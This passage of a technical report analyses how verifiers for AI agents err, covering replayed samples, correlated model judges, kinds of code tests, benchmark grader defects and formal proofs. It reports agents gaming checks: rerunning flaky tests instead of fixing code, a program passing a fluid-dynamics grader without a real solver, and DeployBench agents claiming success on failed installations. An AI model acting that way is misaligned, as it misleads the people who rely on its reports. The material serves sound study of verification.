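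Averages also hide how serious the errors are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

A poor verifier can still help a team compare agents in development but be of little use at runtime. Suppose it accepts 60% of correct work and 40% of wrong work, so that J is 0.2. Agents that are right 30% and 40% of the time would score 46% and 48%. A team could still rank them correctly with about 28 times as many tasks as a perfect verifier would need, if the verifier's error rates were the same for both agents. An FPR just three points higher for the weaker agent would erase the gap. At runtime, 39% of the work the verifier accepted from the weaker agent would be correct, only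 slightly better than the 30% with no check.

For Huang's web agents, the GPT-4o-mini judge overstated the success rate by 7.9 points and accepted 18% of failures. An automatic functional evaluator understated it by 8.6 points and rejected 42% of successes. Without correction, their estimates of the success rate were about equally far off. But experts judged that 27.8% of attempts succeeded, and at that rate these figures imply that about 84% of what the functional evaluator accepted was correct, compared with 64% for the judge. A company that could easily retry failed attempts would want the functional evaluator at runtime, even though it rejects many successful ones.

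### How the conditions differ

| | Design-time use | Runtime use |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Often available, because the team chooses the tasks | Usually none |
| Verifier's errors | The team averages over many tasks | One user bears each error |
| Time and cost per check | Checks can run overnight, and the bill ends with the test | A user may be waiting, and every task adds to the bill |
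| Human review | Experts can label a sample in advance | People can usually review only some cases |
| Undoing actions | The team resets a test environment | Depends on the action; some are permanent |
| Optimisation against the verifier | Strong, through repeated selection and training | Usually weaker, through retries and repairs |
| Drift | Test tasks may not resemble real ones | Real tasks may change after the team measures t and f |
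| A false rejection | Lowers a score or discards a training example | Costs another try, an employee's time or the result itself |

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Veritas* that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a verifier. When there is no reference answer, a verifier may have to rely on records of the run, such as the messages and the contents of the database before and after it.

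Drift can change a score even if the verifier is perfect. When Huang weighted the software projects in SWE-bench Verified equally instead of by number of tasks, one agent's score moved by 12 points. A company whose bugs resemble those of only a few of these projects could see a similar difference.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports Anthropic's finding that, among agents using its models, 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. If irreversible actions occurred at random, more than half of 100-action runs would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so a harness can reserve its slowest checks for them. Microsoft's *Introducing Interwhen* describes a system that checks reversible tool calls in the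 background and stops the agent only if it finds an error. The section on runtime experiments covers the overhead of such checks in practice.

Optimisation is a particular danger in development. Suppose a team compares many versions of an agent. Each is right 30% of the time, but the verifier accepts between 5% and 25% of their wrong work, depending on the version. Their scores will range from 30.5% to 44.5%, and the team will choose the version whose mistakes the verifier accepts most often. At runtime, only 61% of that version's accepted work would be correct, compared with 89% for the lowest-scoring version. Training can make the verifier even more likely to accept an agent's mistakes, as a later section describes.

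### Verifying once and using many times

Sometimes an agent produces something reusable, such as an algorithm, a program or a written rule. The team can then verify it once, under development conditions, and use it many times without an AI agent.

Google's data centres provide a well-documented example. A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has processor capacity, that capacity is stranded, because no further job fits. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that generates programs and keeps improving those that score well, to find a better rule for choosing machines. The paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the result, which is only a few lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

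−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the two ratios is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use equal shares of the free processor capacity and free memory. Suppose a job needs half of the free processor capacity on each of two machines, but half of the free memory on the first and only a tenth on the second. The first machine gets a priority of −3. The second gets −5.8, because the job would leave it with plenty of memory but little processing power to go with it.

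AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator, using past records of jobs and capacity. The team then tested the chosen rule on recent records that the search had not used and deployed it across all of Google's data centres, where measurements confirmed the simulation. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year.

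This was an unusually favourable case for verifying once because the rule's value is an average over a very large number of jobs, which a simulator can measure well. The rule also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor choice wastes some capacity but cannot send the job to a machine that can't run it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes later products of the same kind, including rules for what to keep in a cache and how to reorganise data stored in the Spanner database.

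A mistake in a reusable product can matter much more when each result has to be right. Suppose the booking agent writes a program that calculates refunds. If the team relies on the running example's verifier alone, there is a 21% chance that the accepted program is wrong, and a wrong program will repeat its mistake for every affected customer. But the team can justify far more checking than it could for a single refund. Forty hours of expert review spread over 10,000 refunds is about 14 seconds per refund.

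Testing such a program on past cases finds common faults more easily than rare ones. A random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 1% of refunds, but the same chance of exposing a fault that affects one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases. For rare faults, someone usually has to read the code or prove it correct. When AlphaEvolve rewrote code for a core calculation in language models, its developers used both methods. During the search, a program compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

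Some checks still have to happen every time, because a verified refund program cannot check whether the agent has entered the right booking, and it may go out of date if the airline changes its fares. In Microsoft's system, developers write and review a verifier once, and at runtime the software fills in the details of the customer and the agent's proposed action. If the agent tries to send a refund to the wrong payment method, the verifier rejects the action and returns the reason.

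### Which error matters more

In measurement, the answer depends on how good the agent is. The bias in the score is

f(1 − p) − (1 − t)p

For the 30% agent, wrong acceptances add seven points to the measured score and false rejections remove three. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, wrong acceptances add one point and false rejections remove nine. When comparing two agents of about this strength, a one-point difference in TPR therefore distorts the comparison nine times as much as a one-point difference in FPR. A team with strong agents should check the work its verifier rejects most carefully. False rejections caused by grading faults helped keep Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench to 42%.

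At runtime, wrong acceptances usually matter more, because a rejection often costs only another try. This too can reverse as the agent improves. Suppose, as before, that a wrong cancellation takes an employee an hour to sort out, and that after each rejection an employee handles the request in five minutes. Over 1,000 requests, the verifier's errors then cost:

| Agent right | Wrong acceptances | Time to sort out | False rejections | Time to handle |
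|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 70 hours | 30 | 2.5 hours |
| 95% | 5 | 5 hours | 95 | 7.9 hours |

With these figures, false rejections take up more time in total than wrong acceptances once the agent is right more than about 92% of the time. The company might then loosen the verifier, if this does not let through many more wrong cancellations. If a wrong cancellation took up ten hours instead of one, wrong acceptances would still be the bigger problem at 95%. Blocking too much can also keep the agent from doing its job. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

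For a reusable product, which error is more serious depends on the stage. During a search, a check that wrongly rejects an unusual but excellent algorithm may lose it for good, while a later check can still catch a bad one that was accepted. The final check before deployment should be much stricter, because any fault it misses will recur whenever a customer's case triggers it.

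## Replayed samples: retrying until a check passes

The calculations so far assumed error rates for agents and verifiers. Researchers can measure these rates, and test what retrying achieves, by replaying recorded samples. They record many attempts at each task, use a weak check to choose among them, and grade the choice with a separate, stronger check.

### How a replay works

Suppose a team has its coding agent write 200 patches for the login bug and stores them. To simulate retrying, a program shuffles the patches and runs the website's usual tests on each in turn until one passes. A longer set of tests, including one that submits a single space as the password, then checks whether that patch is correct. The team can repeat this with a thousand different orders, and with a limit of two tries or fifty, without running the agent again. Every retry rule uses the same patches, so differences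 in the results come from the rules and checks rather than from variation in what the agent wrote.

A replay doesn't show how an agent would respond to a rejection, because the agent wrote each stored patch without knowing that any other had failed. In actual use, an agent often sees which test failed and revises its patch, which may fix the fault or merely satisfy the test (a later section covers reviews that lead to repair). Replays also leave out the lasting effects of failed attempts, such as when an agent cancels the wrong booking on its first try.

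The results are also only as reliable as the stronger check. *Probe to Generate* (2026) used deliberately altered versions of SWE-bench Verified's reference patches to find gaps in the benchmark's tests, then added tests to fill them. The new tests lowered the success rates of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. The tests that Yu and colleagues added to the same benchmark rejected about one in five previously accepted patches. The two projects did not grade identical sets of patches, but the difference in their results suggests that estimates of how much accepted work is wrong depend heavily on who wrote the stronger tests.

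### Short programs and longer tests

Stroebl and colleagues ran the replays that much of the later work builds on, using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. The few tests that come with each problem served as the verifier, and the larger test sets in extended versions of both collections served as the ground truth. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They removed problems with apparently faulty tests, including 28 where every program that passed the original tests, from any model, failed the extended ones.

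Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the extended ones. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of retrying could have raised them to its accuracy. Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

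To find the best number of tries, the researchers set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the value of a correct one, shuffled the samples 1,000 times and averaged the rewards. Earlier studies had scored retrying with no penalty, in which case extra tries can only help. With a penalty of 4 times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five tries or fewer, as noted in the section on calculations.

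Wrongly accepted programs also tended to be worse code. When the researchers asked models to follow rules for naming, line length or comments, these programs broke the rules more often than correct ones did. Of ten wrongly accepted programs examined, some had plain errors. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed the extended tests because they reported an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list. The researchers note that problem descriptions often leave such cases open. A few of the "wrong" programs may therefore be reasonable readings of the problem.

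### Do better agents get more mistakes past a check?

In October 2026 Iyengar reanalysed these samples along with several other public collections, covering 26 models, 175 coding-agent systems and seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. Iyengar reports that the false positive rate of HumanEval's original tests rises with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they had reported that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates.

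The two findings seem to contradict each other, but they describe different fractions. Stroebl and colleagues compared models by the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is the FPR as this report uses the term. As agents improve, the share of accepted programs that are wrong can fall while the FPR rises. Suppose two agents each write 1,000 programs and the tests accept every correct one:

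| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 18 | 45 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted (FPR) | 2% | 30% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 15% | 5% |

The stronger agent's mistakes are 15 times as likely to pass, but it makes far fewer of them, so a larger share of its accepted work is correct. If the TPR stays the same, precision falls only when the FPR rises by a larger factor than the agent's odds of being right. In the running example, if the agent improves from 30% to 40% correct, precision stays above 79% unless the FPR climbs from 10% to more than about 16%.

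The FPR might rise because strong models fail on different problems, perhaps ones with worse tests. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, largely ruled this out for language-model judges. They recorded 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models, then had every model judge a sample of the answers. They measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by only 1.2.

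The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it. A better judge did not help much with strong models' answers, on which GPT-4o improved the results little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

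The TPR depended more on problem difficulty. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct work because their own answer was wrong. This mistake appeared in 39% of the false rejections on hard problems.

If more of a stronger agent's wrong answers pass a scoring model, a team may be able to correct for this by moving the threshold. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. Unit tests have no such threshold, so a team using them would have to write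 better tests.

### When a correct attempt exists but the check misses it

More attempts raise the chance that at least one is correct, but the harness still has to identify a correct one. In one of the collections Iyengar used, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, was right on only about 43%, and using more samples did not improve that accuracy.

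Part of the difficulty is that problems vary so much. The model solved the average problem on 27% of its tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Bringing in a second model helped less than one might hope, since Gemma-7B struggled with mostly the same problems. If the two models' failures had been independent, mixing them would have raised success by five percentage points, but the real gain was 1.6. Coding agents overlap in this way too. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 defeated all 175 systems. (Those systems show only whether a correct attempt exists, because no common verifier chose among their patches.)

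The 98% may also be too high, because any attempt with the right final answer counts as a success. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step. Some solutions reached the right answer through a calculation error, an unjustified assumption or a leap with no working. More sampling raised both the number of right answers and the number of sound solutions, but the gap between them remained. The gap was wider when any one of many attempts could count as a success than when a reward model had to choose one. Like Stroebl and colleagues, Wang and colleagues use "false positive rate" for a share of accepted answers. A flawed solution with the right answer is a failure for a student who learns from it, but may not be for an engineer who needs only the number.

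The coding system in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) shows how much the choice of check can matter. It made eight runs at each SWE-bench Verified issue, and each run produced a patch and some tests. An average run solved about 339 of the 500 issues, while a perfect selector would have solved 408:

| Method of choosing among eight patches | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Average single run | 339 |
| Each patch's own tests | 346 |
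| Tests from the other runs as well | 376 |
| Perfect selector | 408 |

A patch's own tests captured only about a tenth of the possible gain, and using tests from other runs raised that to just over half. A likely reason is that when an agent misreads an issue, its tests repeat the mistake.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language-model judges share errors too. In the verdicts that Iyengar analysed on the MATH-500 benchmark, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, that share would have been only about 14%.

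One way to express this is as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r by having judges choose the better of two responses when the right choice was already known. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were therefore worth about 3.5 independent judges.

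The strongest models had more errors in common. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average member. Using different companies' models made little difference, since errors had a correlation of 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Google models.

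The errors of frontier models and small open models were almost uncorrelated, at 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8 independent judges, the most of any panel on those 400 pairs. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three frontier models. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how often each judge is right, so it is not enough on its own for choosing a panel.

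Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern in a panel from seven model families. The judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The best single judge roughly equalled the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other two. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The sample deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, but it would still be a large risk for a harness to treat unanimity as near-certainty.

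### Planning from a small labelled sample

A team must decide how many attempts to make, which model and how many judges to use, and how strict to be. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes these choices using a pilot, typically 8 to 64 recorded attempts per task with known outcomes. It estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs and how much errors overlap. It then predicts the success rate of each option and picks the best one within the budget.

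Iyengar tested the choices on tasks outside the pilot. The table shows how many percentage points each approach's success rate fell below that of the best option in hindsight.

| Decision | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models and attempts, MATH (simulated verifier) | 0.54 | Strongest model: 12.35 |
| Models and attempts, programming contests (real tests) | 0.62 | Strongest model: 0.94; most accurate model for its cost: 3.74 |
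| Number of judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | One call: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| Number of judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | One call: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| Strictness of a patch verifier, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | Fixed threshold: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

No fixed rule did well everywhere, which is the best argument for a pilot. The largest gain, on MATH with small budgets, is less impressive than it looks because one attempt by the strongest model cost more than the whole budget. The rule of using that model therefore returned nothing, a mistake few teams would make. On the programming contests, SPLIT's advantage over the strongest model was small enough to be due to chance. Modelling shared errors reduced SPLIT's losses, which were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large when Iyengar had it assume that errors were independent.

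In the SWE-bench results, the right strictness depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt per issue, a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and the agent could not retry. SPLIT chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. But Iyengar scores a wrong patch and an empty result as equally bad. If a wrong patch does real damage, a team may want the strict verifier even for a single attempt.

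A team with many tasks must also decide which one to attempt next. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, replayed stored attempts at mathematics, coding and formal-proof tasks. On the hardest set, attempting the unsolved tasks in turn solved 14% of the set. A method that favoured tasks a related model had already solved raised this to 27%. The gain remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct work, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong work.

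On hard tasks, even a low FPR lets through many wrong candidates, because they far outnumber correct ones. Each wrong acceptance also removes an unsolved task from the list. Bae limits the conclusions to recurring tasks, such as benchmarks and training problems, and to verifiers that are programs. A company whose customers bring new requests every day has no record of past attempts at them, and without such a record, none of the methods Bae tested did better than taking turns.

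## Engineering accounts: building verifiers for code

Most of the replays used tests that came with a benchmark. A team that uses an agent on its own code has to build a verifier, and can choose from several kinds.

| Verifier | What it observes | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | Results on chosen inputs | Faults on other inputs | Working out the expected results |
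| End-to-end tests | Whole user journeys in the running software | Faults outside those journeys | Slow runs and unstable verdicts |
| Property-based tests | A rule, on thousands of generated inputs | Wrong results that break no rule | Finding rules that are strict enough |
| Comparison with a trusted older version | Differences between the versions | Faults that both versions share | Keeping the old version running and sorting out intended changes |
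| Proof checking | Every input that the formal statement covers | Anything the statement leaves out | Writing the proof and reviewing the statement |
| Model reviewers | The code and its stated purpose | Mistakes that look reasonable to the model | A model call for every review, and false alarms |
| Models trained to score patches | Resemblance to past successes and failures | New kinds of mistake | Many labelled attempts, and recalibration for each new agent |

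### One function under three kinds of test

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a coding agent has to write the function that turns an order's total into the amount due. The shop has two *example tests*, unit tests like those in earlier sections. One checks that a $50 order costs $50, and the other checks that a $200 order costs $180. They run in milliseconds, and a failure shows exactly which case is wrong. But a function that takes a flat $20 off every order of $100 or more passes both tests, even though it charges $10 too little for a $100 order and $80 too much for a $1,000 order.

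*Property-based tests* replace the expected results with a rule, and a software library generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. One rule for the shop is that nobody pays more than the full price or gets more than 10% off. The flat discount soon breaks this rule, since $20 off a $150 order is about 13%. If the agent then changes the discount to 10%, capped at $20, the function obeys the rule for every order, but the $1,000 order still costs $980.

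*Differential tests* run an old and a new version on the same inputs and report any difference in the results. If the shop has an older function that it trusts, the comparison exposes the $20 limit once the inputs include an order above $200. But if the old function wrongly gives the discount only on orders of more than $100, and the agent copies that mistake, both versions charge the full price for an order of exactly $100 and the test reports no difference.

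| What the function takes off orders of $100 or more | Example tests | Property-based test | Comparison with the old function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 10%, up to $20 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 10%, but nothing at exactly $100 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 10% (correct) | Accept | Accept | Reject |

In the last row, the comparison rejects the only correct function because it differs from the old one at $100. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) advises keeping a list of approved differences for such cases. Osmani also recommends testing with random inputs or a sample of production traffic, and the choice matters for this function. If the team tries 10,000 random totals between $0 and $1,000, there is only about a one in ten chance that any is exactly $100.00. A sample of real orders would probably include many such totals,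 because prices are often round numbers.

Mutation testing measures the quality of tests by planting bugs in working code and counting how many the tests catch. Floyd, in *Your Tests Pass. So What?*, describes a suite that passed on the original code but caught only one of ten planted bugs. One of the bugs it missed turned a discount into a surcharge. Floyd also shows that a test can run every line of a function without catching a bug in it, so line coverage is a poor measure of test quality. If that suite missed an agent's mistakes as often as it missed the planted bugs, its FPR would be 90%, and 32% of the work it accepted from the 30% agent would be correct. Planted bugs are usually mechanical edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, so the result is only a rough guide to how well the tests would catch an agent's mistakes.

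### The Claude Code team's tests

Osmani's November 2026 account describes how Anthropic tests Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers believe that agents can work with little supervision, so the account is better evidence of how the team works than of how well its tests perform.

Osmani's first choice is the end-to-end test, which operates the running software as a user would, for example by putting an item in a basket, paying and reaching the confirmation page. Tests of small pieces can all pass while the feature is broken, because they are based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the agent's code. End-to-end tests can also give an agent more information about a failure. In Osmani's example, a small test reports only that it timed out after 30 seconds, while the end-to-end test shows that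 the order button stayed disabled because the payment form never loaded. To run such tests, an agent needs tools for starting and operating the application. Osmani also suggests a "feature map", which lists each feature as a user sees it, how to reach it and the expected result, and which agents can also use as a rubric.

In *Agentic Verification* (2026), Osmani concedes that end-to-end tests are slower than small tests and more often flaky (giving different results on the same code), and recommends keeping only a few valuable ones. An agent learns from flaky tests to rerun a failed test instead of fixing the code. As with resampling, each retry adds another chance to pass, but here the agent reruns the test on unchanged work. If a broken feature passes a flaky test 10% of the time, an agent that can run the test up to ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it pass at least once. Agents run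 slow tests less often, after larger batches of changes, which makes it harder to find the change that caused a failure.

Several of the recommended practices keep the agent from influencing its own verifier. An agent that invents its own examples will tend to choose ones that agree with its reasoning, whereas a property-testing library generates examples without that bias. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, such as writing users' data to a log, the team can add a written rule or a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point. In Anthropic's tutorial *give claude a feedback loop*, the developer writes a test that exposes the bug and saves it before asking for a fix, and a hook then blocks any edit to the test files. The agent can no longer pass by weakening the test, but it could still pass without fixing the bug, as the flat $20 discount would on a protected test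 of the $200 order. The tutorial therefore goes too far in calling a pass proof that the bug is gone.

### Twenty-eight defects in one set of verifiers

Careful engineers still build faulty verifiers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents revive scientific software that no longer runs, or write engineering software, such as a circuit simulator, from a published specification. Grading programs that the agents never see compare the results with the original software in its old environment, with established engineering tools or with reference programs that the researchers wrote. While building and auditing these graders, the researchers found 28 defects in them. Twenty-four made a grader reject correct work, and two made it accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the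 model.

Engineers often validate a grader by running a reference program through it, but if the program and the grading formula share a wrong assumption, they will still agree. Liu and colleagues therefore solved every case by the method that the specification told agents to use, and recorded the error. Four of the graders' error tolerances were tighter than that method could meet, and the researchers deleted one case.

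They found other defects when models working separately agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, three models' logs for an industrial controller were identical to the byte but ran one cycle ahead of the reference. The reference was wrong and contradicted the specification's worked example. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, though. Four candidates once agreed on an area that differed from a correct reference, because the program that generated the case had repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring it and the grading program had not.

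One of the two false acceptances happened because the grader gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. Agents had to write a program that turns a description of a chip's logic into a network of gates. For each of 13 designs, a solver either proved the network equivalent to the description or found an input on which they differed. A program could get full marks with 12 of the 13 designs correct (92%), even though the solver had proved the other one wrong. A percentage threshold makes sense for numerical results that are only approximately right, but not for this task, where a single counterexample proves that the program has an error.

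The second was more serious. The task was to write a fluid-dynamics solver, which normally divides space into a grid and calculates the flow across it. A 134-line program with no grid just evaluated the exact solutions printed in the specification. It also reported a divergence of zero, the ideal value, which means that no simulated fluid appears or vanishes where it should not. The grader accepted this number without recalculating it from the submitted flow. After the researchers renamed one of the program's output fields, without changing any calculations, it passed every check. They withdrew an earlier claim that passing this task showed that models had written genuine solvers, although the three strongest models had in fact done so.

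The ratio of 24 to 2 compares numbers of defects, and one defect can affect many verdicts or very few, so it doesn't mean that graders reject correct work twelve times as often as they accept wrong work. False rejections are also easier to discover, because people look into a strong agent's failures. On a computer-aided drawing task, Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 at each of five reasoning-effort settings. The researchers investigated the identical failures and found two more defects, and after those were fixed, the model scored 31 every time. If the grader had wrongly given it 31 from the start, nobody would have had a reason to look. Auditors have found defects of both kinds in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, as a later section describes.

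### Rerunning experiments on fresh machines

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent has correctly installed the software behind a published research paper. The agent gets the paper, the code and a new virtual machine with almost nothing on it. Checking that the software loads is not enough, because a program can load and still fail as soon as someone tries to use it.

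The verifier runs a shortened version of an experiment from the paper on the finished machine and checks the results in two layers, both hidden from the agent. The first layer searches the logs for common failures, such as missing packages, compilation errors and crashes. The second checks for output that only the real experiment would produce. For AdaLoRA, a method of adapting language models, the verifier runs the paper's own script with 64 training examples and three training steps. Among other things, it then looks for a new file that only one of the method's two core components writes. Five models made 255 attempts in total and failed 181. The first layer caught 82 of those failures, and the other 99 would have passed without the second.

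To validate the verifiers, the researchers built a working installation for each of the 51 tasks by hand and recorded the steps as a script. They ran each script on a fresh machine, and the verifiers accepted all 51 results. The fresh machine matters because a developer's own computer often has some forgotten package that makes the installation work. This shows that each verifier accepts at least one correct installation. A verifier could still reject a different correct installation, although the verifiers look for output in several places to make this less likely. The test does not estimate the FPR, because the researchers did not submit installations they knew to be broken. They note that the manual work limited the size of the benchmark.

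The agents' own checks were much weaker. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it reported success. In the AdaLoRA task, GPT-5.3-Codex tested the method on a toy model, saw it work and finished, but had never installed a library that the real experiment needs. Most of these agents did run a meaningful check, but it was easier than the task or tested something else.

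### Reviewers and scorers that are models

Where nobody has written a test, a language model can read a code change and look for faults. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe several such reviews of each change. First, an agent reads the change without seeing the conversation in which another agent wrote it, so it doesn't see the reasoning that made a mistake seem sensible. When the author proposes merging the change into the shared code, several agents search it for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. Findings that survive the vote block the change until someone resolves them. A separate classifier judges the change's risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

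The agents here vote on findings, whereas the panels in the earlier calculations voted on whole candidates. Dismissing a false alarm prevents a false rejection, but dismissing a real bug may lead to a false acceptance unless a test or a person catches it. A team that adopts this design could therefore check a sample of the dismissed findings.

Claude does all the reviewing in this process and writes most of the code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) examined personal logs of 51 cases in which a model other than Claude reviewed a change that Claude had passed. The other model reported a serious bug in 29 of them. That is a large share, but it comes from one developer's projects, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Measuring how much the different model contributed would require having it and Claude each review the same changes. Hossain and colleagues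 found that judges from different companies shared errors about as often as judges from the same company, which is another reason for caution.

Having a separate model grade the work can help even when both models come from the same company. Osmani reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, a separate grader with a rubric raised success by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

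A team can also train a model to score patches. It collects many past attempts, labels each by whether the patch passed its tests, and trains the model to predict the label from the patch or the trajectory. SWE-Gym, which Liu and colleagues cite, supports training both agents and verifiers. A trained scorer needs no tests for a new task, so it suits a harness that has several patches and no way to check them. However, it learns the errors of the tests that supplied its labels. If those tests accepted the discount with the $20 limit, the scorer would learn to treat such functions as correct. The team also has to choose the threshold carefully, because a fixed threshold lowered the success rate in Iyengar's replay when the agent had only one attempt.

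### Proofs for 123 libraries

The no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries, mentioned in the first section, came from a project that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced in October 2026. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Fuzz tests are small programs that feed generated data to a library to find inputs that crash it, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project has them for many open-source libraries. Claude then had to prove that no input under 64 megabytes could make the program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in assertions. According to EconoTimes, Claude did so for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries.

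Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs about the compiled programs, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). For one program of 18,000 machine instructions, the proof runs to about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A proof checker called Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory, and Claude prepared fixes.

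Verifying compiled code means that users no longer have to trust that the compiler is free of bugs, as Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. It also ties each proof to one type of chip. Claude's proofs are for RISC-V, while most laptops and servers use other designs, such as x86. The same library compiled for x86 is a different program and needs its own proof. Leip, whose company is working on x86, notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

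The discount function with the $20 limit would satisfy this kind of specification because it never crashes, as would the image decoder that gets every colour wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses faults like this, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about its behaviour, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. OpenNET reports that Claude went further for one program in the October project, proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard for its format. This proof was possible because the standard already set out what the program should do.

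Bugs can also lie just outside the code that a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a developer ran a program with Lean proofs 105 million times. The application code had no memory errors, but the developer found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that the program relies on.

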